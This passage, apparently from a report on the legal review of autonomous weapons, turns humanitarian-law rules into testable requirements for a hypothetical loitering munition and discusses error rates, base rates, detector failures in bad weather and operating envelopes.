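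Delegation would save less time than its supporters hope if testing is the slowest step, as Wood and Hamilton's account suggests it often is. In the meantime, the army could go back to using the munition as Version 3, with an operator who can recognise a tank under a pile of tyres, rather than use an unreviewed update or go without the weapon. However, Version 3 needs a working radio link to find and confirm its targets, and an enemy that disguises its tanks with tyres will probably try to jam that link too.

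## Turning legal and ethical rules into testable requirements

Testing new versions of a recognition model on a fixed set of images helps only if someone has decided what counts as passing. The law does not set a pass mark, and engineers cannot test software against words like "feasible" or "excessive". Lawyers and engineers therefore have to turn each rule into requirements, which are statements about the weapon that a test could show to be false. This works well for some rules and badly for others.

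### From a rule to a requirement

Tony Gillespie and Robin West, scientists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, approached the problem as systems engineers. According to *Drone Laws*, the campaign group Drone Wars' critical summary of their article on uncrewed aircraft, they began with the legal principles of necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality. They then asked which people in the aircraft's chain of command a machine could replace while still meeting the legal requirements. They reasoned that people are good at subjective, qualitative decisions and machines at quantitative ones, so the engineer needs a method that "turns qualitative criteria into quantitative ones". They accepted that a fully autonomous armed aircraft might never be acceptable.

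Gillespie (2015) was more confident, writing in *New Technologies and Design for the Laws of Armed Conflict* that a properly planned procurement process can produce systems that comply fully with IHL. That depends on whether every relevant rule can be expressed in numbers without losing its meaning.

Engineers can't turn legal and ethical rules into testable requirements alone. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2013) argues that developers need to know the legal principles that will govern a weapon's use, and that lawyers need to know how soldiers will use it in order to write guidelines that account for its technical limits. Secrecy makes this harder because armed forces often classify the details of a weapon's capability and divide them among people who may not share what they know.

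A derivation can proceed through six questions:

1. Which rule applies?
2. Which decision does it govern?
3. Who or what makes that decision in this version?
4. What information does the decision need?
5. What measurable condition must hold?
6. What happens if the condition fails?

The same rule can produce different requirements for different versions of the loitering munition. In Version 1 the operator applies the rule of distinction, so the video must be sharp enough for a trained person to tell an army lorry from a civilian one. Version 3 needs requirements for both the software's proposals and the screen on which the operator checks them. In Version 4 the recognition software has to meet the standard by itself. The University of Queensland's *Holding autonomy to account* (2021) argues more generally that every machine function that triggers a duty under IHL needs its own design criteria,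 which testers must check against a standard set in advance.

The table applies the six questions to three requirements for Version 4. All the figures in this example, here and below, are illustrative.

| | False targets | Area and time | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Distinction | Precautions: the commander judged attacks lawful only here and for this period | Precautions: the duty to cancel or suspend an attack |
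| Decision | Whether a vehicle belongs to the approved class | Whether to attack at this place and moment | Whether to call off the attack |
| Who or what decides | Software | Commander sets the limits; software applies them | Operator decides; software obeys |
| Information | Camera images | Position and speed of munition and vehicle; time | A genuine abort message |
| Measurable condition | False-target rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence | No attack outside the approved area or time | No attack after an abort |
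| If the condition fails | The army does not field the version | The munition holds off, and ends its search if it no longer knows where it is | The munition disarms its warhead if it can't turn away |

The entries in the bottom row differ in whether the munition can check them in flight. It can detect that it has lost its position, but not that it has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier, since a munition that could tell the two apart would not have made the mistake. Only tests before fielding can show whether it meets the limit on false targets.

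### A limit on false targets

The sensible way to set the 1 per cent limit is to start with the harm it would allow. In the earlier example of the five updates, an error rate of 1 per cent and 10 civilian vehicles per flight meant at least one mistake on about one flight in ten, and few lawyers would be happy with that. On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one mistake among *n* vehicles, with an error rate of *p* per vehicle, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Reducing that chance to one flight in a hundred would require an error rate of about 0.1 per cent per vehicle.

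In a town where the munition met 100 civilian vehicles per flight, an error rate of 1 per cent would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one mistake per flight. Meeting the one-in-a-hundred target would require a rate of about 0.01 per cent. This is a good reason for states to set a higher standard for distinction in a complex city than in a remote, uninhabited area, as they can be expected to do according to the University of Queensland's article.

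The phrase "at 95% confidence" means that software with a true error rate above 1 per cent must have no more than a one in 20 chance of passing the test. Without this condition, a supplier could test the software on ten lorries, record no errors and report a rate of zero.

The requirement also has to define what testers count, which should be vehicles rather than images, because a camera takes many images of the same vehicle. If the software examined 200 images of one bus, with an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each, it would have an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error. The real figure would be lower because errors on successive images tend to occur together, but a low error rate per image could still mean a high error rate per bus.

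An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of vehicle. Suppose that testers use 950 cars and 50 buses, and the software mistakes none of the cars and four of the buses for targets. It meets the limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence overall, yet it mistakes 8 per cent of the buses for targets. A better requirement would read: "For each listed type of civilian vehicle, in the approved conditions, the software shall classify at most 1 per cent of vehicles as targets, at 95 per cent confidence." A second requirement must set a minimum share of military vehicles to recognise, since software that classified every vehicle as civilian would otherwise pass.

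### Attacks outside the approved area or time

The rule "No attack outside the approved area" is incomplete because it doesn't define where an attack takes place. An engineer might choose the point of impact, but a lawyer will also care where the fragments land. The munition also has to decide whether to attack before it dives, when it can only predict where the target vehicle will be.

Suppose the munition's estimate of its position could be wrong by 50 metres, the dive takes 12 seconds, the vehicle can travel at 15 metres per second and the warhead is dangerous out to 30 metres. The vehicle could move 180 metres during the dive, so the munition should start an attack only if the vehicle appears to be at least 260 metres (50 + 180 + 30) inside the boundary. In an approved area one kilometre square, that leaves a square with sides of 480 metres, or 23 per cent of the area. In a five-kilometre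 square, it leaves about 80 per cent. Commanders may be tempted to draw a larger area to make up for the margin, which would defeat the margin's purpose unless they also checked the added ground for civilians.

The time limit works the same way. If the approval lasts 20 minutes and the dive takes 12 seconds, the dive must begin no later than 19 minutes and 48 seconds after the search starts. Jamming can make the position estimate drift, so the requirement should also set a maximum position error, beyond which the munition stops searching.

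This requirement allows no failures, and no number of successful flights could show that a violation is impossible. But it is exact enough for engineers to write in formal logic and try to prove that the system meets it.

### Attacks after an abort

Fire Shadow, a British loitering munition, offers a model for the abort requirement. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 description in which the operator would be able to call off an attack and return the munition to circling, for example if the strike no longer complied with the rules of engagement or could cause excessive collateral damage.

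For Version 4, the difficulty is the word "after". Suppose that an abort message takes one second to arrive and that the munition can't turn away in the last three seconds of its dive. An operator who presses the button four seconds before impact is just in time. If testers start the clock when the munition receives the message, they will miss the radio delay, which may grow under jamming. Starting it when the operator presses the button tests what the commander relies on. The munition should also retain the abort if its computer restarts, and should need a new order before it attacks again.

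If the link has failed, the munition cannot receive an abort message. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA, lists several things a system might do in that case: carry on with its last task, circle while it waits for contact, return to base, destroy itself, or stay in the air without selecting any target that a person had not already chosen. Version 4 as described carries on until its preset limits end the search. An army could instead forbid new attacks once the link had been silent for ten seconds, but an enemy could then disable the munition by jamming it, and jamming is a large part of the reason for wanting Version 4. Testers can establish whether the software follows whichever rule the army picks, but lawyers have to decide whether commanders may give up the ability to cancel for 20 minutes.

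### Keeping the requirements checkable

Testers can check these requirements only if the weapon records what its sensors detected, what it did and when. American developers are beginning to build systems that keep such records. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that modular designs produce simulation logs, hardware test results and flight records that legal reviewers can trace. The US Air Force validated one such design in February 2026, a government-owned architecture with common interfaces that let software from different companies fly the same uncrewed aircraft. However, many companies keep their algorithms secret, so reviewers may see what the software did without being able to examine why.

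Modular software also complicates the requirements. In April 2026 Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched control in flight among programs from three companies. If Version 4 could do the same, an abort would have to work under every program and during every switch, and testers would have to check each combination.

### Rules that resist measurement

A proportionality judgement weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but the two have no common unit. Software can help assess the harm, for instance by estimating how many people are within range of the fragments. The advantage of destroying a lorry, however, depends on what it carries, where it is going and what the commander plans to do next. It may also have to be assessed across more than a single strike, because Australia, as Backstrom and Henderson note, understands military advantage as the advantage expected from the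 attack considered as a whole.

A programmer could still write a formula that permits an attack only if *H* ≤ *kA*, where *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *A* is a score for military advantage and *k* is the number of deaths that each point of advantage justifies. If a lorry scores 2 and *k* is 0.5, the munition may attack it when the expected number of civilian deaths is at most one. Testers could fully verify that the software obeys this rule, but the whole legal judgement lies in somebody's choice of the 2 and the 0.5. The score would also go out of date as soon as the battle changed.

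Backstrom and Henderson consider the judgement somewhat subjective and likely to differ from person to person, and describe compliance with parts of IHL as "part art". They also cite Markus Wagner, a legal scholar who concluded in 2011 that autonomous systems will never be able to comply with proportionality. That is a strong prediction, but a more immediate problem is that no test could show that software had got the judgement right without an agreed answer to compare it with. Testers could ask a panel of experienced commanders to judge the same scenes, but if the commanders disagreed, the test would show only whose judgement the software resembled.

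If attackers remain unsure whether a person or an ordinarily civilian object is a lawful target, the law requires them to presume otherwise. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, an international tribunal asked whether a person contemplating an attack could reasonably believe, given the circumstances and the information available to them, that such an object was contributing to military action. According to the University of Queensland's article, the tribunal considered clothing, activity, age and gender relevant to whether a person was a civilian, and movement, shape, colour and speed relevant to whether an object was civilian.

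A camera can record many of these signs, but their meaning depends on the surroundings. A lorry moving slowly without headlights may be avoiding aircraft or may have a flat battery. Recognition software typically gives each vehicle a score, and engineers can require a minimum, such as 0.95. The score reflects how the image compares with those in the training data, so 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95 per cent probability that the identification is correct. It also leaves out what a local person would know, such as whether it is market day.

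Surrender is hard to detect. The law forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered, so the CNA team asks designers whether a system could recognise a signal that all sides had agreed in advance, recognise surrender by troops who had never learned how to signal to a machine, and tell a surrendering force from a retreating one. For Version 4, the evidence might be a white cloth held out of a hatch, but a thermal camera cannot detect the cloth's colour. Even if the system detected surrender well, soldiers would be tempted to fake the signal. Stumborg and colleagues found the ability to recognise surrender mentioned in only two of the almost 200 documents they analysed, which they took as a reason not to rank concerns by how often people raise them.

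### Dealing with the rules that resist

An army has three main options for these rules. It can leave the judgement they require to a person, use the weapon only where that judgement will rarely be needed, or program a simpler and more cautious rule.

| | Leave it to a person | Restrict the use | Program a cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | An operator approves each strike, as in Version 3 | Only areas that civilians have left | No attack if the software detects a civilian vehicle or anyone on foot within 150 metres |
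| Doubt about status | An operator examines each doubtful vehicle | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks | No attack on a vehicle with a low score or one unlike the training images |
| Surrender | An operator watches until impact | Only targets without a crew | No attack on a stopped vehicle with people outside it |

Leaving the judgement to a person preserves most of the law's purpose, at least if the operator has time to think and understands the situation clearly. It also requires a working communications link, which Version 4 may not have. The commander can instead judge the whole flight in advance, but will know much less about any particular strike.

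Cautious rules are attractive because testers can check them. An attack that would cause no civilian harm can't be disproportionate, so a rule that permits only such attacks would be stricter than the law. But the munition would apply the rule only to the people it detects. Its camera would not show a family asleep in a house 40 metres away, so the rule would allow a strike that a commander with a map might forbid. Enemy drivers could also easily exploit the rule by parking beside a queue of civilians, or by climbing out and standing next to their lorries whenever they heard a drone.

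Restricting which targets a weapon may attack removes much of the doubt about whether a target is lawful before the flight begins. Backstrom and Henderson describe a munition that could detect a T-72 tank, ignore it as a low priority and go on searching for a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher. They presume that such high-priority targets are clearly military, which makes recognition software easier to program. That advantage would disappear if the enemy used ambulances as mobile command posts.

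Version 4 should rely mainly on restrictions on its use, with cautious rules as a second safeguard for cases the commander did not foresee. A distance rule would be of little use in a busy town because the camera cannot see people behind walls. If the army wants to attack lorries there, it should use Version 3.

### Ethical limits beyond the law

A weapon that complies perfectly with the law might still kill someone whom decent soldiers would spare. The CNA study cites a case from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which a young girl in Afghanistan was scouting the position of Scharre's squad for Taliban fighters. The soldiers could lawfully have shot her, but they concluded that it would be wrong and held their fire.

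A state that wants stricter limits than the law sets has to state them separately, because treaties don't contain them. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* leaves ethical and political factors out of its framework to keep it general, though it acknowledges that they matter in practice. This keeps the legal part simpler, but someone still has to decide what else the weapon must not do.

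The CNA team tried to make ethical principles specific enough for a contract. They drew on military doctrine, work on self-driving cars and facial recognition, and publications by groups that want autonomous weapons banned, and extracted 4,641 concerns. After removing duplicates and anything that they could not measure, test or act on, and splitting some entries in two, they had 565 "risk elements", each in the form of a question. They sorted these into 13 "dimensions of autonomous decision-making":

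- common terminology, legal accountability, and training
- the degree of autonomy, the need for it, and command and control
- protected people and objects, civil and natural rights, and the length and area of the mission
- records from before and during operations, cooperation between people and machines, and adequate testing.

A contracting officer can reword a question such as "Can the system recognise a red cross?" as the requirement "The system shall recognise a red cross." The programme manager discards questions that don't apply and divides the rest into essential and desirable requirements. The study recommends making such "ethical use enablers" a mandatory key performance parameter, the Pentagon's category for a weapon's most important requirements. The commander who later uses the weapon inherits any risk that the manager leaves untreated.

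The list is most useful as a guard against omissions, but its requirements need more detail before anyone can test them. "Shall recognise a red cross", for example, needs a distance, an error rate and a rule for an emblem covered in mud. Some of the list's questions would be hard to make testable at all, such as whether the system can tell if a target is valuable enough to risk collateral damage, which only restates the proportionality judgement as a question. The team sent its draft to Pentagon specialists for comment and kept some entries that conflicted with the positions of the commenters' own organisations. It also stayed out of the dispute between "appropriate" human judgement and "meaningful" human control, partly because nobody can measure appropriateness or meaningfulness.

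DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to develop benchmarks that score how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes one approach, developed with DARPA funding by researchers at Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin.

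The example is an armed drone that may attack enemy convoys within set zones. It finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The method combines three measurements. Before any trial, assessors score the ethical difficulty of the mission and the drone's ethical capability, which they judge from its design and test records. A simulator then generates many variants of the scene, and the assessors score what the drone does in each, using data on how it senses targets, reasons about the context and decides whether to attack. These data feed into a tree of claims. The top claim is that the weapon acts ethically, and it is divided into smaller claims until the evidence can support them directly.

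The result is an "autonomous readiness level" for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, made up of a number for law and, where appropriate, a letter for ethics. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. An A denotes "double intention", the principle that an attacker should actively try to reduce civilian casualties and accept some sacrifice to do so. Other letters cover honour and help with difficult choices, such as what to do about child soldiers.

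Keeping the ethical letter grade separate from the legal number is a good decision, since honourable conduct can't make up for an illegal attack. But the scale's most important value depends on a lawyer's judgment of what earns a 1. Its legal categories also need work. The paper describes proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires, whereas international humanitarian law (IHL) compares civilian harm with military advantage. An attack with a small bomb could therefore meet the paper's definition and still be illegal. The paper's list of legal principles also omits precautions, so a weapon might earn an A for sparing civilians in ways that the law already requires. Arkin and colleagues report no scores for any weapon, and the tree of claims was still under development when they described it.

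### The objection to killing by machine

Some people would reject Version 4 even with a perfect score. Andy Myers, whose article on the legal and moral challenges facing air commanders is cited by Backstrom and Henderson, asked whether it is "morally correct for a machine to be able to take a life". Those who answer no often appeal to human dignity. A soldier can recognise the person in the sights as a human being and decide not to shoot, as Scharre's squad did. Software that matches shapes can't do this, so the people it kills die without anyone having considered whether they in particular should be killed. On this view, the wrong lies in how the decision is made, so making the machine more accurate would reduce mistakes but wouldn't remove the wrong.

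Artillery crews also kill people they never see, which is a difficulty for the objection. Its defenders can reply that a gunner at least chose to fire at that place at that moment. Restricting Version 4 to vehicle targets does not avoid the problem, because a strike on a lorry can kill its driver.

Arkin has long argued that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, even when a soldier might have to shoot in self-defence. Arkin has also designed an "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks. Deptula goes further in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, arguing that responsibly designed autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical and that attempts to ban them are counterproductive. If Arkin and Deptula are right about the results,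 refusing such weapons on grounds of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths, and people who object on those grounds would have to say how many more deaths they would accept.

Human Rights Watch argues on both legal and moral grounds that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards" and would weaken "essential non-legal safeguards for civilians" (quoted in Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013, *Out of the Loop*). The legal claim is partly testable. Tests can show whether a particular weapon meets a particular requirement in given conditions, but not that every future weapon will fail.

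Measurement could also help settle Arkin's claim. Researchers could show soldiers and the software of Version 4 the same images, give them equal time to respond, and compare how often each would attack a civilian vehicle. According to the University of Queensland's article, judging whether a machine meets the human standard is challenging, "if not impossible", because real conflicts are so varied. The comparison would also tend to make soldiers look better than they are in combat, because they would not be under fire in a laboratory and fear is one of the weaknesses Arkin expects machines to avoid. Records of real strikes would reflect the effects of fear, but soldiers and machines would rarely have faced the same scene.

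The dignity objection applies at any error rate. A government that accepts the objection can still turn it into a requirement, for example that software shall never select a target with people aboard. Engineers could then test Version 4 against that requirement, and it would fail because it selects lorries with people aboard.

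## Setting the conditions in which the system may be used

Version 4's limit on false targets applies only "in the approved conditions", so an operating envelope has to define those conditions. The same munition can perform well over one district and badly over the next, partly because its software makes more mistakes in surroundings that differ from its training images. Even if its error rates stay the same, a larger share of its attacks will hit civilians where military vehicles are rare.

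### The same error rates in a desert and in a town

Suppose that Version 4's software detects 95 per cent of military vehicles and has a false-target rate of 1 per cent. (These figures are illustrative, as are all the munition's figures below.) The commander needs to know how likely it is that a vehicle the software marks as military really is military. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(military | marked) = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

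Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-target rate and *b* is the base rate, the share of vehicles in the area that are military. The numerator is the share of all vehicles that are military and that the software marks. The denominator adds the share that are civilian and that the software marks by mistake. The table shows the result for 20,000 vehicles.

| Share of vehicles that are military | Military vehicles marked | Civilian vehicles marked | Share of marks that are correct |
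|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 9,500 | 100 | 99% |
| One in 50 | 380 | 196 | 66% |
| One in 200 | 95 | 199 | 32% |

The software is equally accurate in all three rows. In the first, a commander could reasonably expect an attack to hit a military vehicle. In the last, two attacks in three would hit a civilian one, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of distinction. A lawyer could therefore cite the same test report to approve Version 4 for a stretch of front that civilians have left and to refuse it for a town 30 kilometres behind. To make 99 per cent of marks correct in the last row, engineers would have to cut the false-target rate to about 0.005 per cent, or one mistake in roughly 20,000 civilian vehicles.

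The base rate also falls as the weapon destroys its targets. If an area contains 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, one vehicle in 50 is military. Once the munitions have destroyed 15 of the military vehicles, the share is about one in 200, and most of the vehicles marked as military after that will be civilian.

To measure the base rate, an army needs people, or at least different software from the weapon's, to count the military vehicles in reconnaissance images. If it used the weapon's own recognition software, it could overestimate their share. In the last row of the table, that software marks 294 of 20,000 vehicles as military, or about 1.5 per cent, when the true share is 0.5 per cent.

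Real base rates can be far lower than one in 200. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if a classifier detected 95 per cent of missiles and mistook only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, about 30 per cent of the objects it marked as missiles would still be aircraft. Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three crew members died. The board noted that the 60 batteries in the field may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could cause deaths. It judged that the largely automatic way of operating would suit heavy missile attacks but was poorly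 suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more control by operators.

### Accuracy in unfamiliar weather, light and terrain

So far we have assumed that the error rates are fixed, but in practice they change too. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. For radar images, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists new imaging conditions, sensors with other frequencies or resolutions, changes in a target's pose or shape, objects partly hiding it, and jamming. A tank with its turret turned sideways is a small example of such a shift.

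Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured how weather affects object detection in aerial images of a simulated city. They trained one detector on clear images and five others on images dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves, then tested all six on three sets of images with mixed weather. The clear-weather detector's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was 0.75 in clear weather but 0.35, 0.16 and 0.50 on the mixed sets, so about five in six of its detections on the worst set were wrong. Training in bad weather helped only partly. The fog detector's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of objects found, was 0.67 in fog but 0.31 on the worst set. The images were synthetic and each training set had only 1,000 of them, so a fielded weapon might do much better. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat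 separate approvals for fog and for dust as approval for both at once.

Darkness can be worse. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images. They kept each detector's confidence threshold at the value chosen on clear images, because a user in the field can't retune it for every change in the weather. When they darkened the images to the level of dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody. In 300 real night-time drone images, 2 of the 759 people were found. Extra training on moderately dark images improved detection somewhat in darker simulated images but not in real night images.

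When the software detects nobody, an operator cannot tell from that result whether the area is empty or the detector has failed. This is especially dangerous under a cautious rule such as "no attack if the software detects anyone on foot within 150 metres". At dusk the software may miss people who are there, and the rule would then permit the attack.

Infrared cameras work without daylight, but detectors that use them also lose accuracy in new places. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three drone collections. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding and accurately locating vehicles without false detections. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections, 50.8 on a fourth collection with similar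 views, and 25.6 on a fifth, filmed by a drone flying much lower. Most of the drop on the fifth collection probably came from unfamiliarity rather than harder images, because adding real infrared training images from that collection raised the score to 52.3. Adding synthetic infrared images instead, made from ordinary photographs of the new places, raised it only to 40.6.

Switching sensors without retraining causes a similar loss. In *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025), a drone detector trained on visible-light images scored 0.429 out of 1 on thermal images, compared with 0.995 for one trained on synthetic thermal images.

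Infrared detection also works less well at certain times of day. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), the best detector missed more than 40 per cent of the drones in thermal images. Misses were more common for very small targets, against cluttered urban backgrounds and during thermal crossover, when an object and its background are at nearly the same temperature. Crossover tends to happen around dawn and dusk, so both kinds of camera on a munition could perform much worse at the same time. A newer or larger model would not necessarily help, since the choice of training data affected the results more than the choice of model.

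Training the system on more varied data often solves this problem. However, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, concludes that this cannot guarantee coverage of the conditions of use, because nobody can anticipate them all. Military training images are also scarce and expensive to collect.

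### Cues that happened to work in training

Recognition software learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which may have little to do with the objects it is meant to recognize. Researchers showed this in 2004 and 2005 for MSTAR, a long-used American collection of radar images of military vehicles, in which the ground around each vehicle was enough to identify its type.

The problem persists in newer data. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used a larger collection of radar images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on the images with the vehicles blanked out still identified the right type 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Another experiment trained the network on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on new images from those scenes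 but 22.8 per cent on images from a factory, a city and woodland. Blanking out the background raised its accuracy in the unfamiliar scenes to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

Choosing among 40 similar vehicles is much harder than telling a tank from a bus, so these figures do not predict Version 4's error rate, but they show how a test can go wrong. Suppose that most of the army's pictures of military lorries were taken on muddy tracks and most of those of civilian lorries on tarmac. The software may learn to recognise mud instead of military lorries. It would still pass a test on images from the same collection, and the error would appear only when it classified a farmer's lorry on a muddy track as military.

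### Enemies, jamming and other machines

Unlike weather, an enemy will try to defeat the weapon. It could put tyres on tanks to hide them from recognition software, or make civilian vehicles look military so that the attacker wastes munitions on them and is blamed for the deaths. Deception also makes a low error rate in tests a less reliable guide to how often the software will fail in use. If the software fails on one test image in a thousand, the failure would be rare in use if it happened only by chance, but an enemy who discovers its cause can reproduce it on every flight.

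Jamming can cut the radio link, make position estimates drift, and disrupt the way the munition combines data from several sensors. The Lieber Institute notes that jamming makes validation particularly difficult. An army can jam its own weapon on a test range, but it may not know what the enemy's jammers will do. Jamming is likely to be strongest around what the enemy most wants to protect, so the operator may lose contact just as the munition reaches a defended area full of decoys.

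A system's surroundings also include other automated systems. In a third incident in 2003, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile system. The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume their air-defence systems routinely shared and matched data, but the links needed to do this did not exist. Similarly, two loitering munitions might select the same lorry, and the second might arrive after people had run to help the driver. Testing one munition at a time would not reveal this risk.

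### Writing an operating envelope

Makers of self-driving cars also have to state the conditions in which their systems work. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) quotes SAE International, an engineering standards body, which defines an "operational design domain" as the combined operating conditions for which a driving system is specifically designed. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight without snow. The British Standards Institution regards defining this domain as the first step in establishing what an automated vehicle can do.

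*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) separately discusses the operational domain, meaning the conditions a vehicle may actually encounter. These can be endless and change over time. Since nobody can list them all, it is safer to list only the conditions the evidence covers and forbid use in all others. For Version 4, the list might look like this.

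| Condition | Limit | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One mapped five-kilometre square of desert without buildings | Planners, from recent images; the munition, from its position |
| Duration | 20 minutes of searching, starting within an hour of the last reconnaissance | Commander; the munition's clock |
| Target class | Two listed models of tank, viewed within 10 degrees of a tested camera angle | The munition can calculate the angle but cannot confirm the model |
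| Weather and light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon; visibility of at least 5 kilometres; no blowing dust or smoke | Sun from tables; the rest from a drone or observer near the area |
| Civilian presence | Nobody on foot; at least one listed tank for every five civilian vehicles | Analysts, from reconnaissance images |
| Number of attacks | At most five before people examine the results | Commander |

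Each number needs a reason. The ratio of one tank to five civilian vehicles comes from Bayes' rule. At that ratio, a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-target rate of 1 per cent mean that 95 per cent of marks are correct. A lawyer and a commander have to justify that level of accuracy or require a higher one. The cap on attacks is needed because all the munitions run the same software, so if one mistakes a water tanker for a tank, the next probably will too.

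Shaya's results suggest that the radar's viewing angle matters. With the amount of training data held constant, the network's average accuracy was 57 per cent when the viewing angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Gaps in the training angles for individual vehicle types were more dangerous. When the network had been trained on 30 of the 40 types at the test angle but on the other ten only from 45 degrees away, it misidentified 89.5 per cent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. Shaya suggests comparing the viewing angle with that of the nearest reference image for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. If Version 4 had no link to an analyst, it would have to hold off. This is an unusually good kind of limit because the system already has its viewing angle and doesn't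 have to interpret the image.

Weather limits are harder to write well. The envelope needs separate limits for dust and smoke, each based on tests, because a minimum image contrast would not be enough, even though software can measure it. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, heavy smoke and heavy dust reduced contrast by nearly the same amount, but one detector still found 39 per cent of people in the smoke and only 6 per cent in the dust.

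Simulation can help find those limits. Engineers can increase the dust in steps while keeping everything else the same, see where accuracy starts to fall, and set the limit well short of that point. Hofmeijer and colleagues caution that such conclusions are only as reliable as the simulation. Because of the mixed-weather results, testers also have to try combinations, such as light dust with a low sun, before those are included in the envelope.

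Kayser and Pletsch point out that some existing weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others offer pre-programmed modes. Setting limits each time makes users think about what the mission needs. Version 4 could combine the two approaches. The approval would fix outer limits that cannot be exceeded, and the commander would have to enter narrower ones before each launch.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks prepared for a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Conroy (2024) argues that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours, and gives ships' close-in defensive guns as an example. But Conroy doubts that focusing on predictability will prevent the worst outcomes, because in some of the most shocking recent cases people planned the harm and the AI did exactly what they asked. A commander can stay within every limit in the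 table and still order an attack that breaks the law.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A self-driving car company can map and test a city's streets before it offers rides there. An army usually can't test a weapon over enemy territory, so it has to test on ground that looks similar and hope the differences don't matter. Other drivers mostly want to avoid a crash, but an enemy wants the weapon to fail and will try to learn its limits. A ban on attacks near buildings, like the distance rule, would give enemy tank crews a reason to park among civilians.

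Leaving the envelope safely is also harder for a munition than for a car, which can pull over or hand control to its driver. The munition has to keep flying, may have no link to anyone who could take over, and will eventually run out of fuel with an explosive charge on board, so designers have to decide in advance where it should go in that case.

The biggest difference is that a car's domain consists mainly of observable conditions such as road type, speed and rain. The lawfulness of an attack also depends on what people are using an object for, as with the bus that sometimes carries soldiers. Restricting Version 4 to tanks avoids most of this problem, but it also rules out much of what an army might want the weapon for.

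Defensive weapons offer a closer precedent. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), which summarises an expert meeting, describes C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases from incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its computer uses constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to work out the zones in which the gun may fire. The system runs for limited periods, and the commander can switch it off at any time. A speaker at the meeting said that there had been no reports of collateral damage in the previous 11 years. These limits work largely because civilian aircraft follow known routes. Tractors have no published routes, so Version 4 could not have an equally reliable map of the civilians around it.

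### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The software could in principle help by flagging images that differ from its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Some methods flag an object when the classifier's confidence is low. Others flag it when the network's internal representation of it is far from those of all the training examples. Engineers then choose a cut-off, often one that accepts 95 per cent of familiar objects and so wrongly rejects one in 20.

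*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested these methods on everyday photographs of objects outside the detectors' training categories, and the methods missed most of those objects. When the unknown objects resembled known ones, as a zebra resembles a horse, the methods correctly identified about 14 per cent of them as unknown. For the least similar objects, the figure was about 9 per cent for methods that used internal representations and about 3 per cent for the others. The main reason is that these methods can assess only the objects a detector picks up, and the detectors did not pick up most of the unknown ones.

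It is better for a munition to ignore an unfamiliar vehicle than to attack it. But if the vehicle is an ambulance parked beside the target, the munition would attack the target without taking the ambulance into account.

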